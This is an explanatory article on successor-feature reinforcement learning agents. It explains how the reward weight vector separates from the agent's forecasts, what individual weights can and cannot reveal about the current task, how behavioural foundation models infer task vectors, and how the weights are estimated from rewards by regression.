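# Reward weight vectors in successor-feature agents: reading the current task from the agent

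## How successor features separate the forecast from the reward weights

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Many such agents learn a single number for each available move, which is the reward they can expect to follow. An agent with successor features learns several numbers for each move. Each one forecasts how much of some feature of the world will follow, such as metres walked or cups of coffee picked up. A separate reward weight vector holds the weight of each feature in the reward. Multiplying each forecast by its weight and adding the results gives the expected reward. When the task changes, the agent can re-evaluate its old behaviour by changing only the weight vector, so it seems that an outsider could read the agent's current task from that vector.

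### States, actions and values

The standard setting is a *Markov decision process*, a model of an agent acting in an environment step by step. At each step the environment is in some *state*, which for a delivery robot might be its position and battery charge. The agent takes an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, perhaps with some randomness, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives an action for every state.

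A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward by γ once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 at the next step, 9 one step later and 8.1 the step after that. The discounted sum of all future rewards is the *return*. The *action value* Q(s,a) of a policy is the average return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. An agent that knows these values can take the highest-valued action in each state, and by a theorem of Richard Bellman's this gives a policy at least as good as the original.

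### The reward as a weighted sum

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start from an assumption about the form of the reward. Take a transition: a state, an action and the state that follows. Describe it by a list of d numbers, the features φ, which some authors call cumulants. The expected reward of the transition is then

r(s,a,s′) = φ(s,a,s′)·w

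where w is the reward weight vector, also d numbers long, and the dot stands for the inner product: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results.

The equation alone doesn't rule out any reward function because, as Barreto and colleagues point out, one could always make the reward itself a feature and give it weight 1. It becomes restrictive when the features stay fixed while the tasks vary, which is the case they care about. The agent can then represent only the rewards that some choice of w produces. For example, if φ counts only coffee and food, no weights will reward the agent for getting to the office on time.

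The action value now splits in two. Write r₁, r₂, r₃ for the rewards at the next steps and φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ for the features of the same transitions. By definition,

Q(s,a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where E is the average over all the futures that can follow action a in state s under policy π. Put the assumption about the reward in place of each r:

Q(s,a) = E[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …]

Every term contains the same w, and w is not random, so it can come out of both the sum and the average:

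Q(s,a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]·w

What remains inside the brackets is the expected discounted sum of each feature. These sums are the successor features ψ(s,a), and so

Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a)·w

The weights w can be factored out of the forecast only if they stay the same over the whole future it covers. Barreto and colleagues illustrate the idea with an animal whose taste for water and food shifts with thirst and hunger, an example that doesn't quite meet this condition. A thirsty animal that computed ψ·w would value its plans as though it would stay thirsty however much it drank. For tasks that require approaching something at one time and avoiding it at another, an extension called the "option keyboard" computes a new weight vector in every state. Murphy (2025) describes it in his survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning*.

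### Why the forecast contains no reward

An agent does not have to wait for the end of time to learn ψ. Successor features obey a *Bellman equation*, a relation between the forecast at one step and the forecast at the next:

ψ(s,a) = E[φ₁ + γψ(s₁,a₁)]

Here s₁ is the next state and a₁ the action that the policy takes there. The forecast from here equals the features of the coming transition plus the discounted forecast from the place where that transition ends. After every step the agent can compare the two sides and move its estimate a small way towards agreement:

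ψ(s,a) ← ψ(s,a) + η(φ₁ + γψ(s₁,a₁) − ψ(s,a))

with η a small learning rate. Ordinary agents learn action values by the same rule, with the reward standing where φ₁ stands here. Each component of ψ is therefore the action value of an imaginary task that pays one unit of reward per unit of that feature. The actual reward occurs nowhere in the equation, and an agent could learn ψ for a given policy in an environment that never paid it anything.

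*Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, a 2020 DeepMind article by Barreto, Hou and colleagues, illustrates this separation with a commuter who walks to work and always buys coffee on the way. One route has length 4 and passes a café rated 3 stars for coffee and 5 for food, so its forecast is (4, 3, 5). The reward weights depend on the day. When the commuter is late and has already had breakfast, distance matters 1.5 times as much as coffee, with a negative weight because a shorter walk is better, and food has zero weight. When the commuter is hungry, food matters as much as coffee.

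| Day | Weights (length, coffee, food) | Value of the route |
|---|---|---|
| After breakfast | (−1.5, 1, 0) | −6 + 3 + 0 = −3 |
| Hungry | (−1.5, 1, 1) | −6 + 3 + 5 = 2 |

Both rows have the same route and forecast. Only the food weight changes, from 0 to 1, which raises the value by the 5 stars already forecast for food. The example leaves out discounting and chance, so a route and a policy are equivalent here. An agent that stored only action values would have kept the −3, but it could not recover the food rating from it, because a route of length 2 with no coffee would also have scored −3. Keeping the full forecast takes modest extra storage, since with three routes from home the commuter keeps nine numbers instead of three.

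### From Dayan's table to learned features

The idea goes back to Dayan (1993), who argued in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* that an agent should treat two states as similar when similar states follow them. His *successor representation* is the special case of successor features in which each feature marks one state, with a value of 1 when the agent is there and 0 otherwise. The forecast is then a table of expected discounted visits to every state, and w lists the reward for each state. Multiplying each state's expected discounted visits by its reward and adding the results gives the value.

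Such a table needs a finite list of states and grows with each state added. Barreto and colleagues replaced the state markers with features of any kind, which extended the scheme to continuous spaces and let neural networks learn its parts. They say the closest earlier work is probably a 2008 method by Neville Mehta and colleagues, in which the environment supplied both the features and the weights.

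The forecast and the reward weights do not separate completely. Although ψ contains no reward, it is always a forecast under some policy, and that policy usually came from training on some reward. The effect of the policy is easy to see in Dayan's version. In *Predictive representations*, Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) work out the table for an agent in a small maze. Under a policy of random moves, the forecast for one square on the way to the goal is 0.16 discounted visits. Under the best policy for reaching the goal, it is 0.66, and squares off the shortest path drop to zero. The maze and the starting square are the same in both cases. Similarly, if an agent has only been trained to fetch coffee, its forecasts describe what happens when it fetches coffee, whatever weights it receives today.

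An ordinary value network has no counterpart to w. A deep Q-network, for example, takes in a state and outputs one value per action, after training on rewards from a single task. Its parameters encode both the *environment dynamics* (what leads to what) and the reward. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes the standard action-value function as conflating the two. If the reward of one state changes, so do the values of all the states from which the agent might reach it, and the network must relearn each of them. The last layer of such a network also computes an inner product, between the activity of its hidden units and a set of weights, but nothing in the training makes the hidden units forecast anything in particular, and each action has its own output weights. Replacing those weights would not give the value of the same behaviour under a new reward, whereas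 replacing w in a successor-feature agent does, to the extent that ψ has learned to satisfy its Bellman equation.

An agent with several stored policies can combine them by *generalized policy improvement* (GPI). In each state, it computes ψᵢ(s,a)·w for every action a and every stored policy i, then takes the action with the highest value under any of them. Barreto and colleagues proved that if the value estimates are off by at most ε, the resulting policy's value is at least that of the best stored policy minus 2ε/(1 − γ).

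### Where the vector comes from

So far, this section has taken w as given. An agent can get w in several ways, and what an outsider learns from reading w depends on how the agent got it.

A designer can write the reward weight vector by hand. In one experiment, Barreto and colleagues had a simulated two-joint robot arm reach for 12 target locations, only four of which served as training tasks. The features were the negative distances to the 12 targets, and the vector had a 1 for the current target and a 0 for each of the others. Anyone who reads this vector can immediately identify the task, but only because the designer encoded it in a legible form.

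The agent can also estimate the vector from rewards, though the estimate can be wrong. In the same paper's other main experiment, an agent moved through four rooms to a goal, picking up or avoiding objects of three classes on the way. Every 20,000 transitions, the experimenters drew a new reward between −1 and 1 for each class, over a sequence of 250 tasks. The agent wasn't told the new weights, so it fitted them to the rewards it received, which is an ordinary regression problem, and used its stored forecasts in the meantime. Its average return was more than double that of another method that also reused old policies.

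The third origin is random sampling. Before an agent has a task, its developers may train it on many made-up tasks, each with a reward defined by a random vector that doesn't reflect what anyone wants. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to draw the vector uniformly from the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, so that every direction is equally likely.

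Most of these random tasks reward every possible behaviour about equally. This is because the behaviours that an environment allows tend to differ in only a few directions of feature space, and in high dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any few fixed ones. Bendib and colleagues quantify this using the discounted total of every feature under each policy. The variance of returns between policies, averaged over random tasks, equals the sum of the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of those totals, divided by d, and they show that it shrinks towards zero as d grows. They instead make training tasks from recorded behaviour, by adding up the discounted features along a stretch of a trajectory and scaling the result to length 1. Performance on new tasks rose by 20% on average, which suggests that the agents had been learning little from a fair share of the uniformly drawn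 vectors.

### Behavioural foundation models

Random vectors matter because a growing class of agents depends on them. A *behavioural foundation model* is an agent that learns, without any rewards from outside, a whole family of policies indexed by vectors, and receives its task afterwards, when someone infers the vector that fits it. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, test models of this kind on simulated walking, object manipulation and humanoid control. The structure is the one that Barreto and colleagues set out, with the vector renamed z:

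r(s) = φ(s)·z and Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a,z)·z

During pre-training, the model trains a policy for each z it encounters to maximise the reward φ(s)·z. When a user later supplies a reward function, a regression, usually least squares, finds the z for which φ(s)·z is closest to that function. The model then follows the policy for that z with no further learning. If the features can express the reward exactly and pre-training has fully succeeded, that policy is optimal.

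The new letter, z, reflects the vector's additional role. In the last equation, z serves both as the reward weights and as an input that selects which policy's forecast the network gives. Papers therefore describe z in different ways. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) first describes it as the reward weights and adds that these can also be read as "task embeddings", while *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) says the vector may encode either the reward or an optimal policy.

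The forecast and the weights can also be less separate in these models than the equations suggest. Bendib and colleagues observe that choosing actions requires only the product ψ·z, and they give a training objective that depends only on that product. Errors in two components of ψ are then not penalized if they cancel after multiplication by z. The value for task z may therefore be accurate even when the forecasts of individual features are wrong, so the commuter's trick of keeping the forecast and changing one weight is no longer justified.

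The features have also changed. Designers defined features such as coffee and food in advance, but most behavioural foundation models learn φ from data. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) compared many ways of learning φ and found that, among methods that build the features before the forecasts, only Laplacian eigenfunctions worked reliably. These are smooth functions computed from how the states of the environment connect. The forward-backward representation, which learns features and forecasts together, did best overall. In both cases, the entries of z are weights on quantities that nobody chose or named.

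## What the numbers in the vector can and cannot tell a reader

When a designer has chosen and named the features, a reader can interpret each weight wᵢ as the reward for one more unit of feature i while the other features stay the same. The sign shows whether more of the feature raises or lowers the reward, and a weight of zero means that the feature doesn't affect it. The ratio of two weights gives the amount of one feature needed to offset a change in the other. On the late morning, the commuter's weights were −1.5 for length and 1 for coffee, so each extra unit of walking cancels 1.5 stars. A detour of 2 units is worthwhile only if the coffee is more than 3 stars better.

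The size of a weight is harder to interpret. A large weight means that one unit of the feature changes the reward a lot, but it doesn't show how many units the agent will encounter. A choice between actions depends on both numbers, through the product wᵢ·ψᵢ(s,a), where ψᵢ is the forecast of feature i. This product is the feature's *contribution* to the value of the action, and the contributions of all features add up to Q(s,a).

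### Weights and contributions

For example, a delivery robot might have features that count parcels delivered, metres driven and collisions, with weights of 10, −0.5 and −100. It has to choose between two corridors. Each cell below shows the forecast before the arrow and the contribution after it.

| Action | Parcels (weight 10) | Metres (weight −0.5) | Collisions (weight −100) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
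| North corridor | 1.6 → 16 | 12 → −6 | 0 → 0 | 10 |
| South corridor | 1.2 → 12 | 6 → −3 | 0 → 0 | 9 |

The robot goes north because the 4 extra points for parcels outweigh the 3 points lost on the longer drive. The collision weight is ten times larger than the next, but it doesn't affect this choice because neither forecast contains a collision. A reader who had only the vector would guess that collisions dominate the robot's decisions.

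The collision weight still matters. Suppose the robot could also take a short cut through the loading bay, with a forecast of 1.8 parcels, 6 metres and 0.2 collisions. The value of the short cut is 18 − 3 − 20 = −5. Without the collision weight it would be 15, the highest of the three. Contributions explain one choice between particular actions, whereas the weight applies to every action, including those the robot never takes because of it.

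A weight can also have no effect on the agent's choices in any state. If parcels on the upper floor have their own feature but none of the robot's stored policies ever uses the lift, every forecast of that feature is zero. Even a weight of 1,000 on it would then change no choice, and the vector would describe a reward that the agent has no means of pursuing.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) used such contributions to explain an agent's choices. They split the reward into types that people understand, such as fuel cost and crash penalty, and had the agent learn a separate action value for each type. This amounts to a successor-feature agent whose features are the reward types and whose weights are all 1, so each forecast is already a contribution. To explain why the agent prefers one action to another, they subtract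 the other action's contributions from those of the preferred action. For the robot's two corridors, the result is +4 for parcels, −3 for metres and 0 for collisions.

Some reward functions have ten or more types, and the full list is tiresome to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore shorten it to a *minimal sufficient explanation*. They add up everything that counts against the chosen action, then list the points in its favour, starting with the largest, until these outweigh that total. The robot's explanation needs to list only parcels.

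Juozapaitis and colleagues tested minimal explanations on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent fires a rocket's engines to bring it down on a landing pad. A safe landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100. To guide learning, the simulation's designers also added "shaping" rewards for behavior such as moving slowly and getting closer to the pad. In a typical state near the pad, the minimal explanation for firing the main engine consisted of the shaping rewards for speed and distance, and the crash penalty played hardly any part. The same was generally true at other decision points. Juozapaitis and colleagues take this as a warning that the shaping rewards have displaced the real objective. The loading-bay example suggests a milder reading. A well-trained agent will probably land safely whether or not it fires the engine at that moment. If so, the crash penalty cancels out when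 the actions are compared, however much it shaped the policy as a whole.

Contributions explain a choice only if they are all based on the same forecast of the agent's behaviour. An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture, broke this condition by training each component as though the agent would later maximise that component alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in a small grid containing gold, treasure and cliffs. In the cell directly below the treasure, the agent repeatedly moved into a wall until time ran out. The gold component was calculated as though the agent would later collect the gold, and the treasure component as though it would later collect the treasure, so hitting the wall scored higher than taking the treasure and ending the episode. Their own method uses the same next action for all components, the one with the highest total value, and they proved that in the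 tabular case the components converge to the correct values. The Bellman equation for successor features also uses the same next action for every component. The problem returns in a mild form when an agent uses GPI. The agent bases its forecast on whichever stored policy scores best now, but it may switch to another policy one step later, so the mix of features it collects can differ from the forecast.

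Separate contributions also reveal some errors that a single total would hide. In the hybrid architecture, several components that stood for penalties had large positive values, even though a sum of negative numbers cannot be positive. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced the error to the optimiser, which produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified.

The reward types in this work came with the environment. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, let the agent learn how to weigh its forecasts. Their agent forecasts human-defined features, such as future changes in speed or tilt, and passes the forecasts to a *combining function* that outputs the action value. They call an explanation sound if the differences between two forecasts, multiplied by the explanation's weights, add up to the difference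 between the two action values. If the combining function is linear, one weight vector w gives a sound explanation of every choice the agent makes.

Lin and colleagues also allow non-linear combining functions, because it can be hard to find features for which a linear one supports a good policy. For these, they obtain the weights with integrated gradients. They move in small steps from the forecast for the rejected action to the forecast for the chosen one, and average the slope of the combining function with respect to each feature along the way. The resulting weights are sound, but they hold only for that pair of actions in that state, so such an agent has no single vector that a reader could take as its task.

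The explanations exposed a flaw in the agent in two of the three test environments. In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it, and fails if the cart runs off the track. Near the right-hand end, it pushed left, mainly because of the edge. In the mirror image of that state, it pushed left again, towards the nearby edge, and the explanation was mainly about keeping the pole upright. The agent had apparently not learned how much the left edge matters. In Tug of War, a strategy game built on StarCraft 2, an agent under heavy attack in the bottom lane bought a single building there and lost. The agent forecast that a larger purchase would defend the lane, but it gave more weight to the damage it expected to inflict in the top lane. It had never lost to such an attack in training. A single action value could not have revealed that the forecast was good enough and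 that the agent had weighed it wrongly.

These explanations were for experts, and the evidence is weaker for lay readers. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, a 2019 experiment with 124 participants, bar charts of reward types significantly improved people's understanding of an agent only when combined with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect the agent's decisions.

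### Different vectors for the same task

Different weight vectors can describe the same task. The table lists four ways this happens and how each affects the contributions.

| What changes | The same task, written differently | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| The units of a feature | −0.5 per metre is −500 per kilometre | Stay the same |
| The length of w | (10, −0.5, −100) and (20, −1, −200) lead to the same choices | All grow by one factor |
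| The choice among redundant features | With letters, boxes and their total as features, (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (3, 3, −2) give the same reward | Can change, even in sign |
| The basis | (1, 0) on letters and boxes is (½, ½) on their sum and difference | Can change, even in sign |

The size of a weight depends on the units of its feature, but this is the easiest problem to handle. If driving distance is measured in kilometres instead of metres, its weight grows by a factor of a thousand and its forecast shrinks by the same factor, so driving matters just as much as before. Comparing weights across features makes sense only after multiplying each weight by the amount its feature typically varies. A contribution already includes that amount.

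Multiplying the whole vector by a positive number multiplies every action value by that number, so the ranking of actions stays the same. A robot that earns 10 points per parcel makes the same choices as one that earns 1, provided all its other weights are also ten times larger. The length of w therefore does not affect the agent's choices, and many behavioural foundation models fix it. Multiplying by −1 reverses the ranking, so the best action becomes the worst.

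Redundant features are a bigger problem. A feature is redundant if it always equals a weighted sum of the others, as the total number of items equals letters plus boxes. With weights of (3, 3, −2) on letters, boxes and the total, the robot earns one point for each item it delivers, but the negative weight could lead a reader to think that it loses reward for delivering many. Many vectors give the same rewards, so the one reported depends on the fitting method. A least-squares routine that returns the shortest solution would report (⅓, ⅓, ⅔) rather than the simpler (1, 1, 0). Features that tend to rise and fall together are nearly redundant and cause similar problems.

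A *change of basis* replaces every feature by a mixture of features. Let A be any invertible matrix with d rows and d columns. If the new features are Aφ, the new weights have to be A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A, and the reward comes out as before:

(Aφ)·(A⁻ᵀw) = φᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀw = φᵀw = φ·w

The forecasts are sums of features, so they turn into Aψ, and all the action values stay the same as well. For the example in the table, take a robot that earns one point per letter and nothing for boxes, and an action with a forecast of 3 letters and 5 boxes. In the original basis, letters contribute 3 and boxes 0. In the new basis, the sum contributes ½ × 8 = 4 and the difference, letters minus boxes, contributes ½ × (−2) = −1. The value is 3 both times. No experiment on the robot's behaviour could settle which description is the right one, because the two robots do the same thing in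 every situation. (A change of units is the special case in which A only stretches the individual features.)

Reading single weights therefore presupposes that someone has fixed the features, knows their units and has made sure that none is redundant.

### Weights on targets and weights on earlier tasks

The simulated robot arm of Barreto and colleagues meets these conditions about as well as any agent could. Its vector has a single 1 that marks the current target, so the vector is more like a name for the target than a list of preferences. The agent receives this vector from the environment and doesn't have to learn w.

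To interpret the weights, a reader has to know that the features are the arm's negative distances to the targets. If two weights were ½ and the rest were 0, the arm would earn the negative average of its distances to those two targets. This reward is highest at every point on the straight line between them, so the arm could stop halfway, touch neither target, and still earn the maximum reward. A reader who didn't know what the features were might naturally take the same weights to mean "either target will do".

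In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) first trained an agent on a few *base tasks*, then used the rewards of those tasks as its features. The agent moves through a three-dimensional room that contains TVs, balls, hats and balloons, sees only what is in front of it, and picks up an object by running into it. Four numbers define a task, one for each type of object. In the task written 1-100, for instance, the agent gains a point for picking up the first type, loses a point for the second, and gets nothing for the other two.

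This loses nothing as long as the base tasks are varied enough. Suppose the reward for every task is a weighted sum of the same unknown features φ. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the base tasks' weight vectors, so that the vector of base rewards is r = Wφ. If W has as many independent rows as there are features, then φ = W⁺r, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. A new task with reward w·φ then has the reward w·(W⁺r), which is a weighted sum of the base rewards. When W is square, this is the change of basis from above with A = W.

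Each weight is now the amount of an earlier task's reward that goes into the new one. Component j of the forecast under policy i is the ordinary action value of policy i on base task j. Barreto and colleagues used the base tasks' rewards as features because learning features and forecasts at the same time had proved unstable, and the agent observes rewards directly. They add that working in the space of tasks may often be more intuitive than thinking about abstract features. Whether it is depends on the base tasks. If a base task rewards only one type of object, its weight is the value of that object in the new task. The weight on a base task that rewards two types is harder to interpret, because other weights may cancel its effect for one of them.

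In one experiment, they replaced the base tasks with 1000, 0100, 0011 and 1100, a redundant set because the last is the sum of the first two. The task 1-100 then has the weights (1, −1, 0, 0), but (2, 0, 0, −1) describes it equally well, with no weight on the base task that rewards only the second type. The new set is also limited to rewards that treat the third and fourth types alike. If a task gives a point for the third type and deducts one for the fourth, and the agent runs into both equally often, the best-fitting vector is zero everywhere, and a reader would conclude that no object matters. On several tasks that the base set could not express, transfer was worse in some cases, but the effect was generally not strong.

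Barreto and colleagues also describe a case where an accurate vector can be useless. Suppose that all the base tasks had negative rewards instead of positive ones. Weighted sums of them could still express the same set of tasks. But standing still would be the best policy in every base task, so the agent would store only policies that pick up nothing, and GPI could not be expected to do well on tasks with positive rewards.

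### Features without names

An experiment in the 2016 paper, with four rooms and three classes of objects, was a small precursor to the learned features of behavioural foundation models. With hand-built features, each weight was exactly the reward for one class of object. In another version, the agent learned its features from data collected during the first 20 tasks. These features were active over most of the environment, instead of only where there was an object to pick up, and their weights no longer matched the rewards for individual classes. The agent reached good performance sooner than with the hand-built features, possibly because features that are active everywhere give it more to learn from.

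Grimm, Higgins and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks*, proposed a way to learn features that a person might still be able to name. They use an existing unsupervised method to learn a *disentangled* representation from the agent's observations. Each coordinate of this representation tracks one aspect of the world that can change independently of the others, such as an object's horizontal position, vertical position or colour. They then divide each coordinate's range into m equal bins and define one feature per bin, which equals 1 when the coordinate falls in that bin and 0 otherwise. With k coordinates there are k × m features, and each weight is the reward for having one aspect of the world in one range, such as having the object in the leftmost fifth of the room.

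The agent learns one policy per feature, without any external reward, and later finds w for a new task by linear regression. Grimm and colleagues aimed at transfer. If there are k independent coordinates with m bins each, the k × m policies are enough to reach at least (m + 1)ᵏ goals through GPI, where the extra 1 counts the option of ignoring a coordinate. Three coordinates with five bins each would give 15 policies and at least 216 goals. The scheme only covers tasks where the order of the steps doesn't matter, so it can handle tidying toys into a box but not cooking a meal.

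The bins make the vector easier to read, but they are redundant because each coordinate always falls into exactly one of its bins, so its features add up to 1. Adding 5 to every weight for horizontal position and subtracting 5 from every weight for colour leaves the reward of every state unchanged. A reader can therefore compare the weights of the leftmost and rightmost bins, but not the weight of a position with the weight of a colour. Someone also has to work out what each learned coordinate represents, and the names are accurate only to the extent that the coordinates are disentangled.

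Without such a structure, the axes of a learned feature space may be arbitrary. Nakshbandi, An and Du (2026) prove this in *Sparse-TD-JEPA* for TD-JEPA, a behavioural foundation model that learns features by predicting its own future features. Applying the same rotation to the feature space and everything that depends on it leaves every term of the training objective unchanged, so training does not favour one set of axes over another. The meaning of any single weight in such an agent therefore depends on an orientation of the axes that the reader does not know.

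### Reading the inferred reward map

A reader can interpret the vector w without interpreting its individual coordinates. The vector assigns a reward φ(s)·w to every state s, and these rewards together form the inferred reward map. To read the map, a reader can compute the reward for a large set of states, such as those in the training data, sort the states by reward, and inspect the highest and lowest. If the top hundred all have a simulated robot standing in the same corner of a maze, the task is probably to get to that corner. The lowest states show what the reward penalises.

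Changing the basis, or moving from one solution to another among redundant features, can change individual weights but leaves the map of scores φ(s)·w the same. Lengthening w multiplies every score by the same factor, so the order of the states stays the same. Since the scale is arbitrary, Nakshbandi and colleagues divide the scores in their maze maps by the average score of states more than 10 metres from the goal, which lets them compare maps from two different agents.

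The map shows immediate rewards, not values, so a state one step before the goal may score zero and still be an excellent state to be in. (Nakshbandi and colleagues write V(s) for the map and sometimes call it a value estimate, although they define it as an estimate of the immediate reward.) The map also doesn't show whether the agent can reach the highest-scoring states. The states themselves can be hard to interpret. A position in a maze is easy to picture, but the four-legged robot in one standard benchmark has a state of 78 numbers, and a reader would need to render it as an image or compute a few familiar quantities from it, such as speed and height.

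Even a stable map may be too blurred to identify a task. Nakshbandi and colleagues plotted TD-JEPA's map for a task in which an ant-like robot has to reach a point in a maze. The scores stayed high across nearly the whole room that contained the goal, so a reader could have identified the room but not where in it the goal was. They argue that dense features cause this blur. When all the coordinates of φ are active in every state, many of them vary for reasons unrelated to the reward. A least-squares fit still gives each of them some weight, which adds noise in tasks where fewer than 1% of the transitions carry a reward.

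The proposed remedy, Sparse-TD-JEPA, adds one line to the training code. For each state in a training batch, it rescales the feature vector φ(s) to length √d, which places it on a sphere, and computes its ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. It then averages this norm over the batch, multiplies it by a small constant, and adds the result to the training loss as a penalty. In ordinary regression, such a penalty shrinks the coefficients and pushes some of them to zero. On a sphere the vector's length is fixed, so the penalty can only turn it towards directions in which few entries are large.

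The *effective dimension* measures how many entries are really in use. For a vector x it is

d_eff(x) = (|x₁| + … + |x_d|)² / (x₁² + … + x_d²)

With four features, the sphere has radius 2. The vector (2, 0, 0, 0) has an effective dimension of 4/4 = 1, (√2, √2, 0, 0) has 8/4 = 2, and (1, 1, 1, 1) has 16/4 = 4. On the sphere, the ℓ1 norm equals √(d·d_eff), so reducing the norm also reduces the effective dimension. The more familiar penalty on the sum of squares would have no effect, because that sum equals d everywhere on the sphere. On its own, the ℓ1 penalty makes entries above a threshold grow and those below it decay. In training it competes with the prediction losses, and the features settle at a compromise between the two.

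The penalty applies to each state's features separately. It doesn't act on the reward weights or force different states to use the same few coordinates. Every state can therefore have only a few active features even when the weight vector has no zeros.

Nakshbandi and colleagues tested the method on 65 tasks. Twenty come from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC), where simulated bodies walk, run or move to a point. The other 45 come from OGBench, a collection of mazes, puzzles and object-moving tasks. For each task, the agent inferred its vector from a set of labelled states.

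| Average over tasks | TD-JEPA | Sparse-TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| DMC (return) | 661 ± 6 | 714 ± 3 |
| OGBench (success rate) | 38.0% ± 0.8 | 48.4% ± 2.3 |

The sparse version had the higher average in all 13 domains, and in nine of them it also beat the seven other methods compared. It was still far behind in some of the others. For example, it succeeded 46.0% of the time at moving a single cube, while the best competitor succeeded 79.4% of the time.

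The maps improved as well. In the maze, the sparse agent's scores peaked at the goal and fell towards the edges of the room. To measure this, Nakshbandi and colleagues fitted a straight line between each state's map score and its distance from the goal, and computed R², the share of the variation in scores that the line explains. The DMC tasks have no goal position, so they used the true reward in place of distance. In their main comparison, the sparse map fitted significantly better in every domain except the navigation task in a large maze. When they varied the number of labelled states from 10,000 up to the whole dataset, the advantage was significant over nearly the full range in six of nine domains. In one of the puzzle domains, neither map had any reliable relation to distance.

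Distance from the goal is an imperfect measure of whether the map is correct. If a task gives reward only at the goal, a perfect map would have a single spike there and be flat everywhere else, so a linear function of distance would fit it badly. A high R² therefore indicates that the map points towards the goal from far away, which helps a reader find the goal but does not mean that the map reproduces the reward. For the DMC tasks, the map is compared with the reward itself, which is a more direct test.

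Sharper maps also don't directly produce better behaviour, because the agent doesn't choose its actions by climbing the map. It follows the policy that pre-training attached to its task vector. Nakshbandi and colleagues suggest that a blurred map leaves the policy without a local signal to follow, and they show episodes in which the TD-JEPA agent circles near its starting point or wanders around the goal room. But better features could have improved the map and the policies separately.

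Their analysis shows that the penalty must have led the agent to learn different features. If it had only rewritten the same features in a sparser basis, the map would have stayed exactly the same, by the argument about changes of basis, but the map changed. The gap between the sparse and dense maps also stayed roughly constant as the number of labelled states grew, whereas a gap due to noise in the fit would have shrunk.

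The ℓ1 penalty makes training favour particular axes, so single coordinates of the vector could, at least in principle, stand for something. Without the penalty, the axes are arbitrary, because TD-JEPA's objective has the same value when the feature space is rotated. Rotation can change the effective dimension, however. In the 50-dimensional space used here, a random rotation raises the effective dimension of vectors from 1 to about 32, and the ℓ1 penalty is much lower for the unrotated vectors. Nakshbandi and colleagues leave to future work what individual dimensions mean and whether the sparse features capture anything about a task beyond the distance to its goal.

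## Estimating the weight vector from observed rewards

If a designer does not give an agent its weight vector, the agent can estimate it from experience by linear regression of the reward r on the features φ. The estimate therefore has the usual weaknesses of a regression result, and a reader who knows them can often recognise them in the weights.

### Two ways to compute the fit

The usual measure of a bad fit is the squared error (r − φ·w)², averaged over transitions. Barreto and colleagues reduce it one transition at a time. After each step the agent updates the vector by

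w ← w + α(r − φ·w)φ

where α is a small learning rate. The bracket holds the prediction error, which is the reward that arrived minus the reward that the current weights predict. Multiplying it by φ shares out the correction in proportion to how active each feature was. A feature with the value zero keeps its old weight.

The other way is to collect a batch of transitions and solve for the best vector directly. At the minimum of the average squared error, the errors that remain have no correlation with any feature:

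E[φ(r − φ·w)] = 0

Here E is the average over the batch. Since φ(φ·w) equals φφᵀw, rearranging gives

w = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹E[φr]

The d × d matrix E[φφᵀ] holds the average product of every pair of features, and the vector E[φr] holds the average product of each feature with the reward. As Ollivier (2025) points out in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, only E[φr] involves rewards. An agent can therefore compute the matrix in advance from transitions without reward labels, and needs rewards only to estimate the d entries of E[φr]. If the task is to reach a single goal state, it needs no labelled samples, because E[φr] is then the feature vector of the goal, up to a scale factor.

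For example, take an agent with two features, coffee and food, that has seen three transitions:

| Features (coffee, food) | Reward |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.8 |
| (0, 1) | −1 |

E[φφᵀ] is diagonal with entries 2/3 and 1/3, and E[φr] is (1.8/3, −1/3), so the solution is w = (0.9, −1). The coffee weight is the mean of the two coffee rewards, which differ, so errors of 0.1 and −0.1 remain.

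The online update gets there gradually. Starting from (0, 0) with α = 0.5, the vector moves to (0.5, 0), then (0.65, 0), then (0.65, −0.5). If the agent keeps repeating the same three transitions, the food weight settles at −1, but the coffee weight keeps alternating between 0.93 and 0.87 because each update moves it partway toward the latest coffee reward. A smaller α narrows this swing but slows learning. The weights read from an agent that learns online therefore depend partly on the last few rewards.

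### When the data leave something out

Suppose the agent had never picked up any food, so the third transition is missing. The matrix then has a zero in place of the 1/3 and no inverse, and many weight vectors fit the data equally well, as with redundant features. A routine that returns the shortest solution gives a food weight of zero. The online update leaves the weight at its starting value, which was a small random number in the experiments of Barreto and colleagues. In both cases, a reader cannot tell from the weight whether the agent has never encountered the feature or has found it to be worthless.

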